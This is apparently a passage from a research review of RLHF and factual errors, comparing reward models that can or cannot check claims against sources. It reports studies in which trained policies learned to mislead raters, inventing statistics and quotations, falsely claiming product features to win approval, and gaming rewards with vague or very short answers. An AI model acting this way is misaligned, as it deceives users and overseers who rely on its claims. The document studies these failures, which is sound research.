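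The two F1 scores may not reflect equal sensitivity either. If about half of the sentence parts contain a relevance error, as the reward model's estimates suggest, a detector that flagged every part would have an F1 of about 0.65 for relevance errors, compared with about 0.40 for factual errors. On this measure, the relevance reward model was barely better than flagging everything, while the factual one was much better. Standardised margins on minimal pairs would avoid this problem.

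The reward models that supplied the training signal also produced the error rates in the table, which could make the trained policies look better than they are. Human judgements of 200 test questions showed a similar pattern, with fewer factual errors and little or no improvement in relevance. All the factual errors in the study concerned supplied passages, so it can't compare errors that contradict a source with errors that come from gaps in knowledge. The preference reward model agreed with raters on only 57% of comparisons, but training on it still removed 13% of the factual errors, so a reward model with weak overall accuracy can still penalise a particular error enough to reduce it.

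### Poor labels or missing facts

If a reward model penalises knowledge-gap errors less than source-contradicting ones, the cause may be poor labels from raters who could not check the claims. The reward model may also lack the relevant facts itself, as in the Leaning Tower example, and good labels don't supply those facts for new claims. Unequal penalties therefore support the checkability explanation only if they result from the labels.

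Results from the reward models that Malik and colleagues trained suggest that both causes matter. With the base model fixed, switching from one preference dataset to another changed factuality accuracy by 9 to 13 points. With the data fixed, moving from an 8-billion-parameter base model to a 70-billion-parameter one raised accuracy by 5 to 8 points, and larger models typically store more facts. The first comparison probably overstates the effect of good labels, because GPT-4o supplied the preferences in the more successful dataset and also helped label the benchmark. A reward model trained to agree with GPT-4o therefore has an advantage on that benchmark, including on any claims GPT-4o got wrong.

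Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *From Faithfulness to Correctness*, trained a reward model on unusually well-informed labels. They took answers to queries from Tencent's search engine, each with supporting documents, and split the answers into about 93,000 sentences. One rater marked whether each sentence agreed with the documents. A second rater, who could search the web and consult reference works, then marked whether it was true.

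An answer can be faithful or unfaithful to its source, and correct or incorrect, which gives four combinations. Suppose an outdated page says a museum closes at five, but it now closes at six. The answer "five" is faithful but incorrect, "six" is unfaithful but correct, and "seven" is unfaithful and incorrect. If the page were up to date, "six" would be both faithful and correct. A rater who had only the outdated page would approve "five" and reject "six", and a reward model trained on those labels would penalise the correct answer.

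The reward model first classified each sentence as faithful or unfaithful, then generated reasoning about whether it was true. The table compares its F1 score for incorrect sentences with those of simpler versions.

| Reward model | F1 on incorrect sentences |
|---|---|
| Trained on whole-answer scores | 0.256 |
| Trained on sentence correctness | 0.319 |
| Judges faithfulness, then correctness | 0.324 |
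| Also reasons between the two judgements | 0.338 |
| Also trained with reinforcement learning | 0.345 |

About 12% of the test sentences were incorrect, so flagging every sentence would give an F1 of 0.22. The best version's F1 of 0.345 is not far above that. It could mean, for instance, that the reward model caught about a third of the incorrect sentences and that about two-thirds of its flags were wrong. The raters had searched the web, but the reward model had only the query, the documents and what it had learned in training, so missing facts are a plausible cause of the low score. It also contributed that so few sentences were incorrect. Further reinforcement learning with correctness as the only reward made detection worse, and detection improved only when the researchers added a bonus for catching incorrect sentences.

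Ma, Shi and colleagues do not report F1 separately for the four combinations. That breakdown would have shown whether the reward model mostly missed sentences that the documents contradicted, which it had the evidence to catch, or sentences on which the documents had no information or were wrong.

The weak detector still helped in training. The researchers trained one policy on a general preference reward and another on the same reward combined with the correctness reward. On 94 difficult search queries, GPT-4.1 labelled an average of 13.3% of sentences incorrect with the preference reward alone and 8.4% with both. On 100 questions from a public dataset, the figures were 8.2% and 5.1%. The correctness reward alone did not reduce the share of incorrect sentences relative to the untrained policy. Low sensitivity to an error therefore doesn't mean that the error will survive training, though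 these test sets are small and the result depended on combining the rewards.

Tests of AI judges, which developers increasingly use in place of trained reward models, also suggest that some errors come from missing facts. In *RealFactBench* (2025), GPT-4o's fact-checking accuracy was 70% on claims from before its training cutoff and 49% on later ones, though the later claims might also have been harder in other ways. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) examines the mistakes of a reward model that writes a critique before scoring, and lists a lack of expert knowledge among the main causes.

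Giving a judge the source can reveal differences it would otherwise miss. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) had GPT-5 mini rate how closely pairs of answers about an article agreed. About 36% of the pairs it rated nearly equivalent without the article scored below 0.7 out of 1 when it had the article. But the prompt with the article also included an instruction to consider whether the answer used the article's key terms, so the article may not account for the whole change.

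Having the source does not guarantee that a reward model will penalise an error strongly. *RAG-RewardBench* (2024) tested 45 reward models on responses based on retrieved documents. The best reached 78% accuracy, although these models can exceed 90% on general tasks. Accuracy averaged 10% lower on detailed citation errors than on helpfulness. Errors that contradict the source may receive a weak penalty even when a careful rater could easily check them.

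No published study seems to have tested one reward model on matched pairs of both error types, with and without evidence in its input. Such a test could separate the effect of poor labels from the effect of missing facts. Researchers would train some versions of the reward model on labels from raters who had the answers and others on labels from raters who did not, and would include the relevant evidence in the input for some versions in each group. They would then measure each version's score gap on knowledge-gap pairs about facts absent from all versions' training data.

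The hypothetical reward gaps below are the Bradley–Terry values for raters who prefer the accurate response 55% of the time (0.2) and 90% of the time (2.2).

| Version of the reward model | If labels are the limit | If missing facts are the limit | If both are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformed raters, no evidence | 0.2 | not applicable | 0.2 |
| Informed raters, no evidence | 2.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Uninformed raters, evidence supplied | 0.2 | not applicable | 0.2 |
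| Informed raters, evidence supplied | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

The middle column covers reward models whose raters already had the answers, as in the Tencent study. The pattern in the first column might not show up in accuracy alone. With enough training data, a reward model that encodes the relevant facts can learn to score accurate responses higher, even from labels that are only slightly better than chance. It might then rank nearly every pair correctly, but with a gap of only 0.2 between the two scores.

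If the labels are what limits the penalty, better-informed raters will strengthen it, as the checkability explanation predicts. If the reward model lacks the facts it needs, paying for more careful raters will achieve little, and developers would do better to give the reward model evidence, as the Fact-RLHF method does. Ordinary RLHF may often be closest to the last column, since its raters usually lack the answers and its reward model often comes from the same family as the policy, and so probably lacks many of the same facts. In that case, improving only the labels or only the reward model's evidence would leave the penalty almost unchanged, and researchers who tried just one could wrongly conclude that checkability doesn't matter.

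## Training on source-based tasks when the reward sees more or less

If the checkability explanation is right, a policy that has the source should keep making errors about it when the feedback comes from someone who doesn't have it. Half of the crossed design is enough to test this. Two policies receive the source, but the feedback draws on it for only one of them. Three training experiments from 2023 to 2025 come close to this comparison, but each also changed something else. A re-examination of the 2024 experiment has greatly altered what we can conclude from it.

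### Captions for the reward model

The earliest of the three used images as the source. In *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) applied RLHF to LLaVA, an open model that answers questions about images. In one example, LLaVA said a fire hydrant's yellow cap was red.

Crowd workers looked at each image and compared two responses from the supervised model. They chose the one with fewer hallucinations and considered helpfulness only to break ties. The researchers collected 10,000 comparisons for $3,000. The workers could check responses against the image, but the reward model was less able to. It started as a copy of the supervised model, so it probably misread images in similar ways, and in early runs it sometimes missed the policy's hallucinations.

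The researchers' remedy, Fact-RLHF, gives the reward model text about the image. For most images this is five human-written captions from an earlier dataset, and for some questions it is a written explanation of the answer. The reward model receives this text both when it learns from the comparisons and when it scores the policy's responses, but the policy never receives it. If a response describes a motorcyclist and no caption mentions one, the reward model can give the response a lower score. The comparisons stay the same, so the captions change what the reward model can check but not what the raters could check.

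| Training of the 7-billion-parameter policy | Reward model | MMHal-Bench (0 to 6) | LLaVA-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | none | 1.8 | 86.3 |
| RLHF | 7 billion parameters | 1.8 | 87.8 |
| RLHF | 13 billion parameters | 1.8 | 93.4 |
| Fact-RLHF | 13 billion parameters, with captions | 2.1 | 94.1 |

MMHal-Bench has 96 questions written to make an earlier LLaVA model hallucinate, and GPT-4 rates the responses. LLaVA-Bench measures general quality relative to GPT-4's answers. A larger reward model improved general quality but left the MMHal-Bench score at 1.8. Only the policy whose reward model had captions scored higher on it, which seems to show that missing evidence had limited the reward model.

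However, the last two rows differ in more than captions, because Fact-RLHF also adds fixed terms to the reward. About 30% of the training questions had a known answer (yes or no, or one of four options), and a correct response to these earned 2 extra points. Most questions also had a length penalty. When a question asked for a detailed description, 50 extra tokens lowered the reward by about 2.2 points, the same as the Bradley–Terry gap for an error that raters catch 90% of the time.

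The length penalty especially complicates the comparison because Sun, Shen and colleagues attribute ordinary RLHF's failure on MMHal-Bench to a drift toward longer responses, which the penalty discourages. They don't report a policy trained with the captions alone or the extra terms alone, so we can't tell which produced the 0.3-point gain.

It isn't clear that hallucination fell. GPT-4 scores a response from 0 to 2 if it contains a hallucination and from 3 to 6 if it doesn't, depending on how informative it is. A response's score can therefore rise from 0 to 2 even if it still contains a hallucination. The paper's appendix gives the share of responses that contained one.

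| Policy | Average score | Responses with a hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, supervised | 1.76 | 67% |
| 7 billion parameters, Fact-RLHF | 2.05 | 68% |
| 13 billion parameters, supervised | 2.43 | 55% |
| 13 billion parameters, Fact-RLHF | 2.53 | 57% |

The suppression rate was roughly zero for both sizes. With 96 questions, the test could easily miss a real drop of several points, but the higher scores seem to have come mostly from more informative responses. These figures give little support to the claim that better-informed rewards reduce hallucination, though people often cite the paper as evidence for it.

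The two supervised models differ more from each other than either does from its Fact-RLHF version. The larger one also receives images at a higher resolution, and it hallucinated on 55% of the questions, compared with 67% for the smaller one. Some of LLaVA's errors may therefore come from details it can't make out. A model may not have all the information in an image it is given, so a wrong answer about a blurred sign is closer to a knowledge-gap error than to a source-contradicting one. The researchers apply Schulman's argument about imitation here too, because labellers don't know what the model can see in an image.

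They also used the reward model with captions to filter out 30%, 50% or 70% of the supervised training data before training a model on the rest. The MMHal-Bench score hardly changed. They suggest this was because filtering gives the model no negative feedback about its own errors, or because the reward model was still too weak.

Researchers could run the missing control by training one policy with only the extra reward terms and another with only the captions, then comparing their hallucination rates as well as their scores. More recent research on image models, such as *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?*, compares errors that are easy to verify with errors that are hard to verify.

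### Approval without accuracy

In a 2024 experiment, Wen and colleagues used questions about passages averaging about 5,000 tokens. Each question had one right answer and one tempting wrong one. They first trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to imitate 531 examples in which someone chose an answer and argued for it. They then used reinforcement learning to train it to produce answers and arguments that scored well with a reward model.

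The researchers repeated the training with two different reward models. One was trained on data from Khan and colleagues' study, in which people judged arguments about stories. The other was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' responses to their own prompts.

35 people judged responses from before and after training without knowing which was which. They had three minutes per question and could consult the whole passage. Their approval rate is the share of responses they considered correct.

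| Reward model | Approval rate | Raters' error rate | Wrong answers that raters accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story judgements | up 6.0 points | 42.9% before, 58.5% after | 41.0% before, 65.1% after |
| Chatbot Arena | up 9.4 points | 40.8% before, 48.2% after | 46.7% before, 70.2% after |

The policy's correctness barely changed with either reward model. The last column covers only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions can't explain the rise. Most individual raters also made more errors after training (71% with the first reward model and 76% with the second).

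Part of the change was in how the policy argued. Before training, it sometimes began by defending one answer and ended up defending the other. After training, it argued more consistently and fabricated more convincing evidence for its choice. When asked what redirecting funds to open-access journals could do, the trained policy wrongly answered that publishers would have more money and invented statistics to support this. The rater agreed, citing those statistics.

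That rater had the passage on screen. But a passage of 5,000 tokens takes roughly 15 minutes to read, and the raters had only three minutes, all of which they used. So although checking a quotation against a passage is among the easiest kinds of checking, supplying a source did not make these errors reliably checkable, and training made them harder to catch. With the first reward model, raters ended up less accurate than chance, so further training on their judgements could have made the policy worse.

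Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026) that in most cases the policy could not have answered correctly. We therefore can't conclude that errors about the passage persisted because the reward could not check them.

### Who could see the passage

Chandna and colleagues reran the experiment, planning to build on it, and found that their trained policies gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The published starting checkpoint already answered B to 88.5% of questions. They then found that the training code cut the passage to 482 tokens before giving it to the policy.

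| Who or what | Access to the passage |
|---|---|
| Policy during training | The opening only |
| Both reward models | None |
| People behind the story judgements | Quotations that software had verified, but not the whole story |
| People behind the Chatbot Arena preferences | None, as they judged responses to their own prompts |
| People who judged the trained policy | The whole passage, for three minutes |

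Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o each passage in full and shortened form and asked whether the shortened version still contained enough information to answer the question. It judged 88.6% of the shortened training passages and 86.4% of the shortened validation passages insufficient. GPT-4o can make mistakes, but it correctly answered 95% of the training questions and 92% of the validation questions from the full passages, so it could evidently understand them.

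A policy that has enough information for 12% of the questions and guesses on the rest will be right about 56% of the time at best, so even a perfect reward could have raised correctness only slightly above chance. The lack of improvement is therefore weak evidence about whether feedback needs the source. For most of the errors, the policy didn't have the relevant part of the source, so they were closer to knowledge-gap errors, not source-contradicting ones. The policy also couldn't abstain, because the task required an answer.

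The original researchers defend both choices in a reply printed with the forum version of the critique. They withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check long articles, and they point out that common training software also shortens inputs. Chandna and colleagues object that the paper mentions neither choice. They add that the judges in the earlier story studies could rely on verified quotations, while a reward model without the story can't tell real quotations from invented ones.

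Shortening the passage for the reward seems a reasonable way to model raters who can't check. Shortening it for the policy as well is harder to defend, because raters' lack of time doesn't stop a model from reading its own input. The experiment therefore changed both what the reward could check and what the policy could read, which a test of checkability needs to keep separate.

Chandna and colleagues then reran the training with the Chatbot Arena reward model. They first reproduced the original pattern, in which the reward rose and correctness fell slightly. Next they gave both the policy and the reward model the full passage, switching to Llama 3.1 8B to handle the longer inputs. They also had the policy reason before answering and changed the reward model's prompt to distinguish verified quotations from unverified ones. A further run kept the new model and the reasoning step but removed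 the full passages.

| Set-up | Policy sees | Reward model sees | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, rerun | Opening | No passage | Slightly lower after training |
| New model, without full passages | Opening | No passage | Stayed near chance |
| New model, with full passages | Whole passage | Whole passage | Rose from 49% to 72% |
| Missing control | Whole passage | No passage | Not tested |

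The contrast between the second and third rows suggests that access to the passage made a large difference, but it doesn't show whether the policy or the reward model needed that access. The policy may have improved simply because it could now read the passage, with a reward model that would have favoured well-supported arguments anyway. Or it may have needed a reward model that could catch its mistakes. The fourth row would separate these possibilities, and it is also where the checkability explanation makes its clearest prediction. If the policy reached 72% there too, the reward model would not have needed the passage.

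The other results are less certain. In the second row, the reward no longer rose at the expense of correctness, even without the passages, so the original pattern depended partly on the older model or its prompts. The researchers didn't find out which. Each run took about three days on eight high-end processors, and the researchers could do only one run at a time. They didn't repeat the human evaluation. Part of the rise to 72% may reflect formatting, since incomplete responses were common early in training and the training curve began at 36%, well below the 50% expected from guessing.

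Chandna and colleagues argue that this experiment gives an unrealistic estimate of how strongly ordinary RLHF rewards models for misleading people, though they don't dispute that optimising for feedback can have this effect.

### Training with the answer key

The 2024 study by Wen and colleagues did include an informed reward, although people sometimes describe it as having none. In an appendix, they report training a further policy with the answer key, rewarding it only when it chose the right answer. They then had people judge its responses to 160 of the 250 test questions.

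This policy became more accurate, and people's acceptance of its wrong answers rose much less than it did for the policies trained with learned reward models. This suggests that those policies learned to persuade because their rewards were imperfect, rather than because of reinforcement learning itself. The result also fits the checkability explanation, since a reward based on the truth gave better results than one assigned without a way to check the answers.

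But the reward from the answer key depended only on the final choice, so it did not encourage good arguments. The policy's explanations therefore stayed unconvincing, and many people marked themselves as unsure, which the researchers counted as not approving. People may have accepted fewer wrong answers because the arguments were poor, even if the arguments contained just as many invented quotations. No policy received feedback from a fully informed rater, who would have read the passage, rejected wrong answers and marked down false statements in the arguments.

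The study's programming task offers a cleaner comparison of weak and thorough checking. In the main experiment, the model was rewarded when its program passed the two easiest tests for a problem. The researchers chose this rule because their evaluators typically wrote only two or three simple tests. After training, people's approval rate rose by 14.3 percentage points, and the share of faulty programs they accepted rose from 29.6% to 47.9%, but correctness barely changed. Another model was rewarded only when its program passed every test, an average of 34 per problem. That model became more accurate, and people's confidence in their judgments of its programs was better calibrated.

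Here the policy usually had the information it needed, and the difference came from how thorough the check was. However, the training code shortened about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense code that people found hard to evaluate. The result supports the general idea that errors persist where the reward doesn't check for them. But a faulty program isn't a false claim about a source, so the result doesn't show how quickly errors that contradict a source would fall.

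### Feedback before and after the outcome

RLHS, the 2025 study that used the same kind of shopping task as *Machine Bullshit*, avoids the main problem with the passage experiment. The policy always sees the whole product table, and the researchers vary only what the feedback is based on. The table lists a price and eight features for each of three products, though some entries are unspecified. The customer, which in the main experiments was a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, can't see the table.

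Liang and colleagues collected 10,000 training comparisons for each task. Under immediate feedback, the simulated customer compared two conversations before finding out whether the product met the requirement. Under hindsight feedback, the customer first saw a simulated outcome, such as the television turning out not to be 8K.

They scored the result for the customer separately. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product that lacks the required feature scores −1. Buying a suitable product scores the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so the maximum score is 1.

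To see why the timing matters, suppose a customer needs an 8K television and the table lists a model as 4K. The assistant claims that it is 8K, and the customer is 95% sure that the claim is true. If a suitable purchase is worth 1 and an unsuitable one is worth −1, the customer expects buying it to be worth 0.9 (0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 1). An honest answer leads to no purchase, which is worth 0, so immediate feedback favours the lie. Once the customer learns that the television is 4K, the purchase is worth −1, so later feedback favours the honest answer.

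In the general version of this argument, immediate feedback averages the outcome over the customer's beliefs after the conversation, which the assistant can change. This is close to the problem Lang and colleagues described for raters who see only part of a situation. Hindsight feedback averages over outcomes from a simulator that doesn't receive the conversation as input, so the assistant can improve its score only by changing what the customer buys.

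Liang and colleagues also show how much delay helps when the outcome unfolds over time. If feedback comes after *N* further steps, the difference in value between two outcomes can be wrong by at most

γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

where γ, a number below 1, is how much each step's reward counts relative to the one before. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, this bound is 3.1 after 10 steps and 0.05 after 50. A tenant who gets a wrong notice period from a lease summary may not discover it until moving out, so feedback an hour later would be no better informed than feedback on the spot.

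The researchers trained Llama 2 7B with PPO and DPO. PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, trains the policy against a separate reward model, while DPO fits the policy directly to the comparisons.

| Feedback and algorithm | Customer's rating (−1 to 1) | True value to the customer (−1 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate, PPO | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Hindsight, PPO | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Hindsight from a smaller simulator, PPO | 0.49 | 0.12 |
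| Immediate, DPO | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| Hindsight, DPO | 0.35 | 0.18 |

Only an unsuitable purchase scores below zero, and none scores below −1. An average of −0.71 therefore means that at least 71% of the simulated customers bought something that didn't meet their requirement, even though the assistant had the table. Almost all of them were very satisfied with the service. Some may have bought because of claims about features the table didn't specify. But *Machine Bullshit* found that false claims also rose when the table marked the feature absent, so a policy can make errors about information in its own context when the feedback can't detect them.

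Under immediate feedback, the true value was lower with PPO than with DPO, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The earlier formula predicts this if raters prefer the false claim to the truth, because *d* is then below 0.5 and moving further from the starting checkpoint adds errors. But the two algorithms also differ in other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of how far each policy moved.

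In the third row, the assistant's own small model simulated the outcomes. Its simulations were less accurate, but the policy trained on them still had a positive true value. So the simulator didn't have to be more capable than the policy, whose claims could not influence the simulated outcomes. The researchers don't report a run with a weaker rater, so we can't tell from this result how capable the rater has to be.

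Some of the improvement may come from fewer purchases, the equivalent of abstention in this task. An assistant that talked every customer out of buying would score 0, so this could explain most of the change from −0.71 to 0.18. Fewer purchases would still spare customers from unsuitable products, but they wouldn't mean the assistant had become much better at finding suitable ones. Reporting unsuitable purchases, suitable purchases and decisions not to buy separately would show how much of the change came from each.

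### Real customers and other tasks

A study with 200 people tested whether the difference holds outside simulation. Each person shopped with a version of Llama 3 8B trained on either immediate or hindsight feedback. They rated the service from 1 to 5 before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement.

| Training feedback | Rating before outcome | Rating after outcome | True value | Buyers who regretted the purchase |
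|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

Before they learned the outcome, real people rated the two assistants almost identically. We can roughly estimate *d* from these ratings as the probability that a random customer of the second, better assistant would give a higher rating than a random customer of the first. If the ratings are approximately normal, *d* was 0.49 before the outcome and 0.71 after it. The later figure is still well below 0.9, partly because customers of the worse assistant sometimes made suitable purchases and people differ in how generously they rate.

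The effects may have spread beyond shopping. Liang and colleagues trained models only on shopping conversations, then tested them on TrustLLM, a general benchmark that includes hallucination tests. On question answering, accuracy was 0.41 for the original Llama 3 8B, 0.38 after immediate feedback and 0.52 after hindsight feedback. On summarisation, it was 0.42, 0.43 and 0.51. Gains over the original model were much smaller on a second benchmark, HaluEval, at between 0.01 and 0.04. HaluEval tests whether a model recognises hallucinations in text rather than whether it writes them.

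If this kind of transfer is real, giving raters the source could also reduce errors on closed-book questions. Researchers using the crossed design couldn't assume that what raters see on one task affects errors only on that task, so they would need to test each policy on both tasks before pooling any results.

Hindsight feedback also changes more than whether raters can check a claim, because they judge the whole purchase. The outcome doesn't expose a false claim if the customer buys nothing, and the assistant may be rated down for a customer's bad choice even when it described everything accurately. A more direct control would show raters the product table, but no outcome, before they compare the conversations. If that worked as well as hindsight, access to the facts would explain the improvement.

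Unlike *Machine Bullshit*, the study also doesn't report separate rates of false claims for the different kinds of table entry, although its design contains most of what this comparison needs. If hindsight reduced false claims about features marked absent but not about features left blank, that would support the error-origin explanation. The result would still need careful interpretation, because a simulator can read a feature marked absent from the table, but for a blank entry it has to make up an outcome or follow a fixed rule. Its feedback could then be less reliable for the errors that the assistant lacks the information to avoid.

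## Training when knowledge-gap errors can be checked

A closed-book question comes with no source, so feedback on the answer has to rely on outside evidence, such as the web or an answer key. If knowledge-gap errors persist because they are hard to check, they should fall once the reward is based on that evidence. They have fallen in several experiments since 2023, sometimes by more than half. But the trained models rarely learned the missing facts. They mostly made fewer claims or declined to answer, which makes it harder to tell which explanation the fall supports.

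### How a retrieval-based reward works

Checking open-ended text by hand is slow and expensive. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, cite an earlier finding that professional fact-checkers took about nine minutes to check each model-written biography, and that checking 505 of them cost about $2,000. Researchers who want to train on thousands of responses therefore automate the checks.

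A system can compute a retrieval-based reward by splitting the response into claims, searching for each one and judging it against the results. The search tool that Findeis and colleagues gave AI raters follows the same steps. Suppose a model writes that Yo-Yo Ma was born in Paris in 1951 and is a renowned flautist. Ma was born in Paris, but in 1955, and he plays the cello, so the response scores one out of three.

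VeriScore is a graded reward of this kind. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* introduced a simpler reward, Binary RAR (for "retrieval-augmented reward"), which doesn't split the response. A judge model compares the whole response with eight retrieved passages and gives it 1 if it finds no contradiction and 0 if it finds any. The sentence about Ma would score 0, and would still score 0 if only the instrument were wrong. Judging the whole response at once is also two to four times faster.

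The passages come from up to ten web pages per prompt, which the researchers collected before training by searching with a reference response. If the policy invents a detail that none of those pages mentions, the judge finds no contradiction and the response can still score 1. A response of "I don't know" also contradicts nothing, so it gets the same score as a correct answer.

### What the evidence changed

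The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, in several ways and measured errors on two sets of long responses and two sets of short questions. The last column shows the average score on ten tests of general ability, and higher scores are better.

| Training | Biographies: claims wrong | Other long responses: claims wrong | Short questions: answers wrong | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
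| None (starting checkpoint) | 76.2% | 47.6% | 60.6% | 61.6 |
| Imitating the most accurate responses | 75.3% | 46.5% | 60.2% | 61.2 |
| DPO on more and less accurate pairs | 66.9% | 39.8% | 57.2% | 61.2 |
| RL, judge of overall quality | 80.4% | 50.3% | 58.4% | 60.6 |
| RL, VeriScore | 51.7% | 29.5% | 42.3% | 59.6 |
| RL, Binary RAR | 45.8% | 29.2% | 27.6% | 62.2 |

On biographies, the suppression rate was 40% for Binary RAR, 32% for VeriScore and 12% for DPO. Across both long-form sets, Binary RAR lowered the error rate from 61.9% to 37.5%, a suppression rate of 39%.

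The fourth row comes closest to feedback from a rater who can't check. Its judge scored overall quality from 0 to 10, and long-form errors rose. In one example, correcting a factual error raised this judge's score by only 0.1. This is what the checkability explanation predicts. However, the judge also had a different task, since it was rating quality rather than looking for errors. A cleaner control would have the Binary RAR judge look for errors without the retrieved passages.

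The researchers used VeriScore to choose the DPO pairs, so DPO and the VeriScore policy learned from much the same evidence. Yet the DPO row shows that DPO removed well under half as many long-form errors. DPO learned from a fixed set of responses that the starting model had written, while the reinforcement learning runs kept scoring new ones. Someone comparing a DPO study of one error type with a reinforcement learning study of another could easily mistake this difference in training for a difference between the error types.

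Despite its gains, the VeriScore policy fell from 54.7 to 42.2 on AlpacaEval, which uses an AI judge to compare open-ended responses. The Binary RAR policy stayed near the starting score, at 53.9. The VeriScore policy could raise its graded score with true but vague or irrelevant statements. Binary RAR can also be exploited, because very short responses contain little to contradict, and one policy did this when the researchers set the KL penalty too low. The researchers also stopped training if a checkpoint lost more than 10% on any of the general tests, so the stable scores in the last column are partly a result of that rule.

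### Feedback with no outside evidence

Two years earlier, Tian and colleagues asked whether the outside evidence was necessary. They fine-tuned two small Llama models with DPO to write biographies and answer medical questions, using one of two methods to choose the preferred response in each pair.

The reference-based score was the share of a response's claims that Wikipedia supported. For the confidence-based score, which used no reference, GPT-3.5 turned each claim into a question, such as "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?", and Llama-1-7B answered it 20 times. If 18 answers agreed, the claim scored 0.9, whether or not those answers matched it. This score assumes that a model repeats what it has stored but varies its guesses. The table gives the average number of right and wrong facts per response, on people and illnesses that were not in the training data.

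| Model and preference data | Biographies: right | Biographies: wrong | Medical: right | Medical: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1, supervised only | 13.8 | 12.2 | 10.8 | 6.3 |
| Llama-1, Wikipedia | 14.8 | 3.8 | 10.9 | 4.5 |
| Llama-1, confidence | 10.6 | 2.9 | 12.3 | 6.9 |
| Llama-2, supervised only | 12.2 | 5.2 | 11.8 | 6.8 |
| Llama-2, Wikipedia | 17.1 | 2.0 | 12.5 | 3.5 |
| Llama-2, confidence | 11.3 | 2.1 | 11.4 | 4.8 |

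On biographies, training with the confidence score reduced wrong facts about as much as training with Wikipedia did. The Llama-1 policy's wrong facts fell by 76%, even though its feedback came from a model that had no more information about these people than the policy itself. This counts against a strict version of the checkability explanation, in which a rater needs access to the truth. It suggests that consistency can partly substitute for evidence, at least where wrong answers are guesses that vary from sample to sample. A consistency check would miss a popular misconception, because the model would repeat it every time.

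The table also shows that policies trained on Wikipedia kept or added correct facts, while those trained on the confidence score lost some in biographies. On medical questions, the confidence score did much worse than Wikipedia, and the Llama-1 policy trained on it made slightly more factual errors than before training.

Tian and colleagues used the same automatic checker to build the Wikipedia preferences and to count the errors, which could exaggerate the improvement. So they had people check the Llama-1 responses against the relevant Wikipedia articles. In these human checks, accuracy rose from 58% to 85% for biographies and from 66% to 84% for medical answers, so most of the improvement seems real.

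Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Dawn After the Dark*, also found that RLHF reduces hallucination by different amounts in different domains. They built a benchmark of 8,770 questions in biomedicine, finance, science, education and general knowledge. GPT-4 listed the factual statements in each response and marked them true, false or unknown without consulting any source, and only the false ones counted as hallucinations. GPT-4 agreed with human labellers on 92% to 95% of statements, but any invented detail it marked "unknown" did not count. Domains where GPT-4 has less stored knowledge to check statements against could therefore look more accurate than they are.

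### More right answers, fewer claims or more abstention

A policy can reduce its false claims by replacing them with true ones, leaving them out, or declining to answer. Only replacing them gives the user the missing fact.

In long responses, Binary RAR reduced errors mainly by getting the model to make fewer claims. The average number of claims per biography fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. Wrong claims per biography therefore fell 76%, from about 21 to 5, nearly twice the 40% drop in the share of claims that were wrong.

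After Tian and colleagues trained Llama-2 using Wikipedia, the average number of correct facts in its biographies rose from 12.2 to 17.1. The test covered different people from the training, so the training can't have taught the model those extra facts. The model must have stated more of what it had already stored.

On short questions, Binary RAR reduced errors by getting the model to abstain more often. PopQA asks for facts about people, places and works, and GPQA has difficult multiple-choice science questions. In both tests, the model was prompted to answer "I don't know" when uncertain. The starting rates of correct answers and abstentions below are calculated from the published error rates and the accuracy on attempted questions.

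| | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA, before | 20% | 8% | 71% |
| PopQA, after | 18% | 55% | 27% |
| GPQA, before | 49% | 1% | 50% |
| GPQA, after | 44% | 28% | 28% |

The paper's abstract describes these results as 44.4% and 21.7% fewer incorrect answers, but those figures are percentage-point decreases. The suppression rates are 62% on PopQA and 43% on GPQA.

Right answers fell slightly on both tests, so the whole improvement came from abstention. The policy abstained selectively, since declining PopQA questions at random would have cut its right answers to about 10% instead of 18%. When the researchers told it to guess anyway, it got 20.6% of PopQA questions right, compared with 20.2% before training. Training had hardly changed its knowledge, only whether it answered when it was likely to be wrong.

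### What happens when only the score for abstention changes

Binary RAR changed both the evidence behind the reward and the value of abstaining. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared two rewards that differed only in the value of abstaining, with checkability held constant. They trained models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, with a verifier that marked each answer right or wrong. One reward gave +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, including "I don't know". The other was the same except that it gave 0 for an abstention.

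| Closed-book CRAG questions | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before training | 40.1% | 15.4% | 44.5% |
| Llama, abstention scores −1 | 42.8% | 0.0% | 57.2% |
| Llama, abstention scores 0 | 38.7% | 45.0% | 16.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, before training | 30.6% | 21.3% | 48.1% |
| Qwen, abstention scores −1 | 35.3% | 0.2% | 64.5% |
| Qwen, abstention scores 0 | 24.9% | 66.4% | 8.7% |

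When abstaining scored −1, training with a reward that detected wrong answers made wrong answers more common, because the policies stopped abstaining and most of their new guesses were wrong. Better checking alone can therefore increase knowledge-gap errors. Neither of the original explanations predicts this without the extra assumption about abstention.

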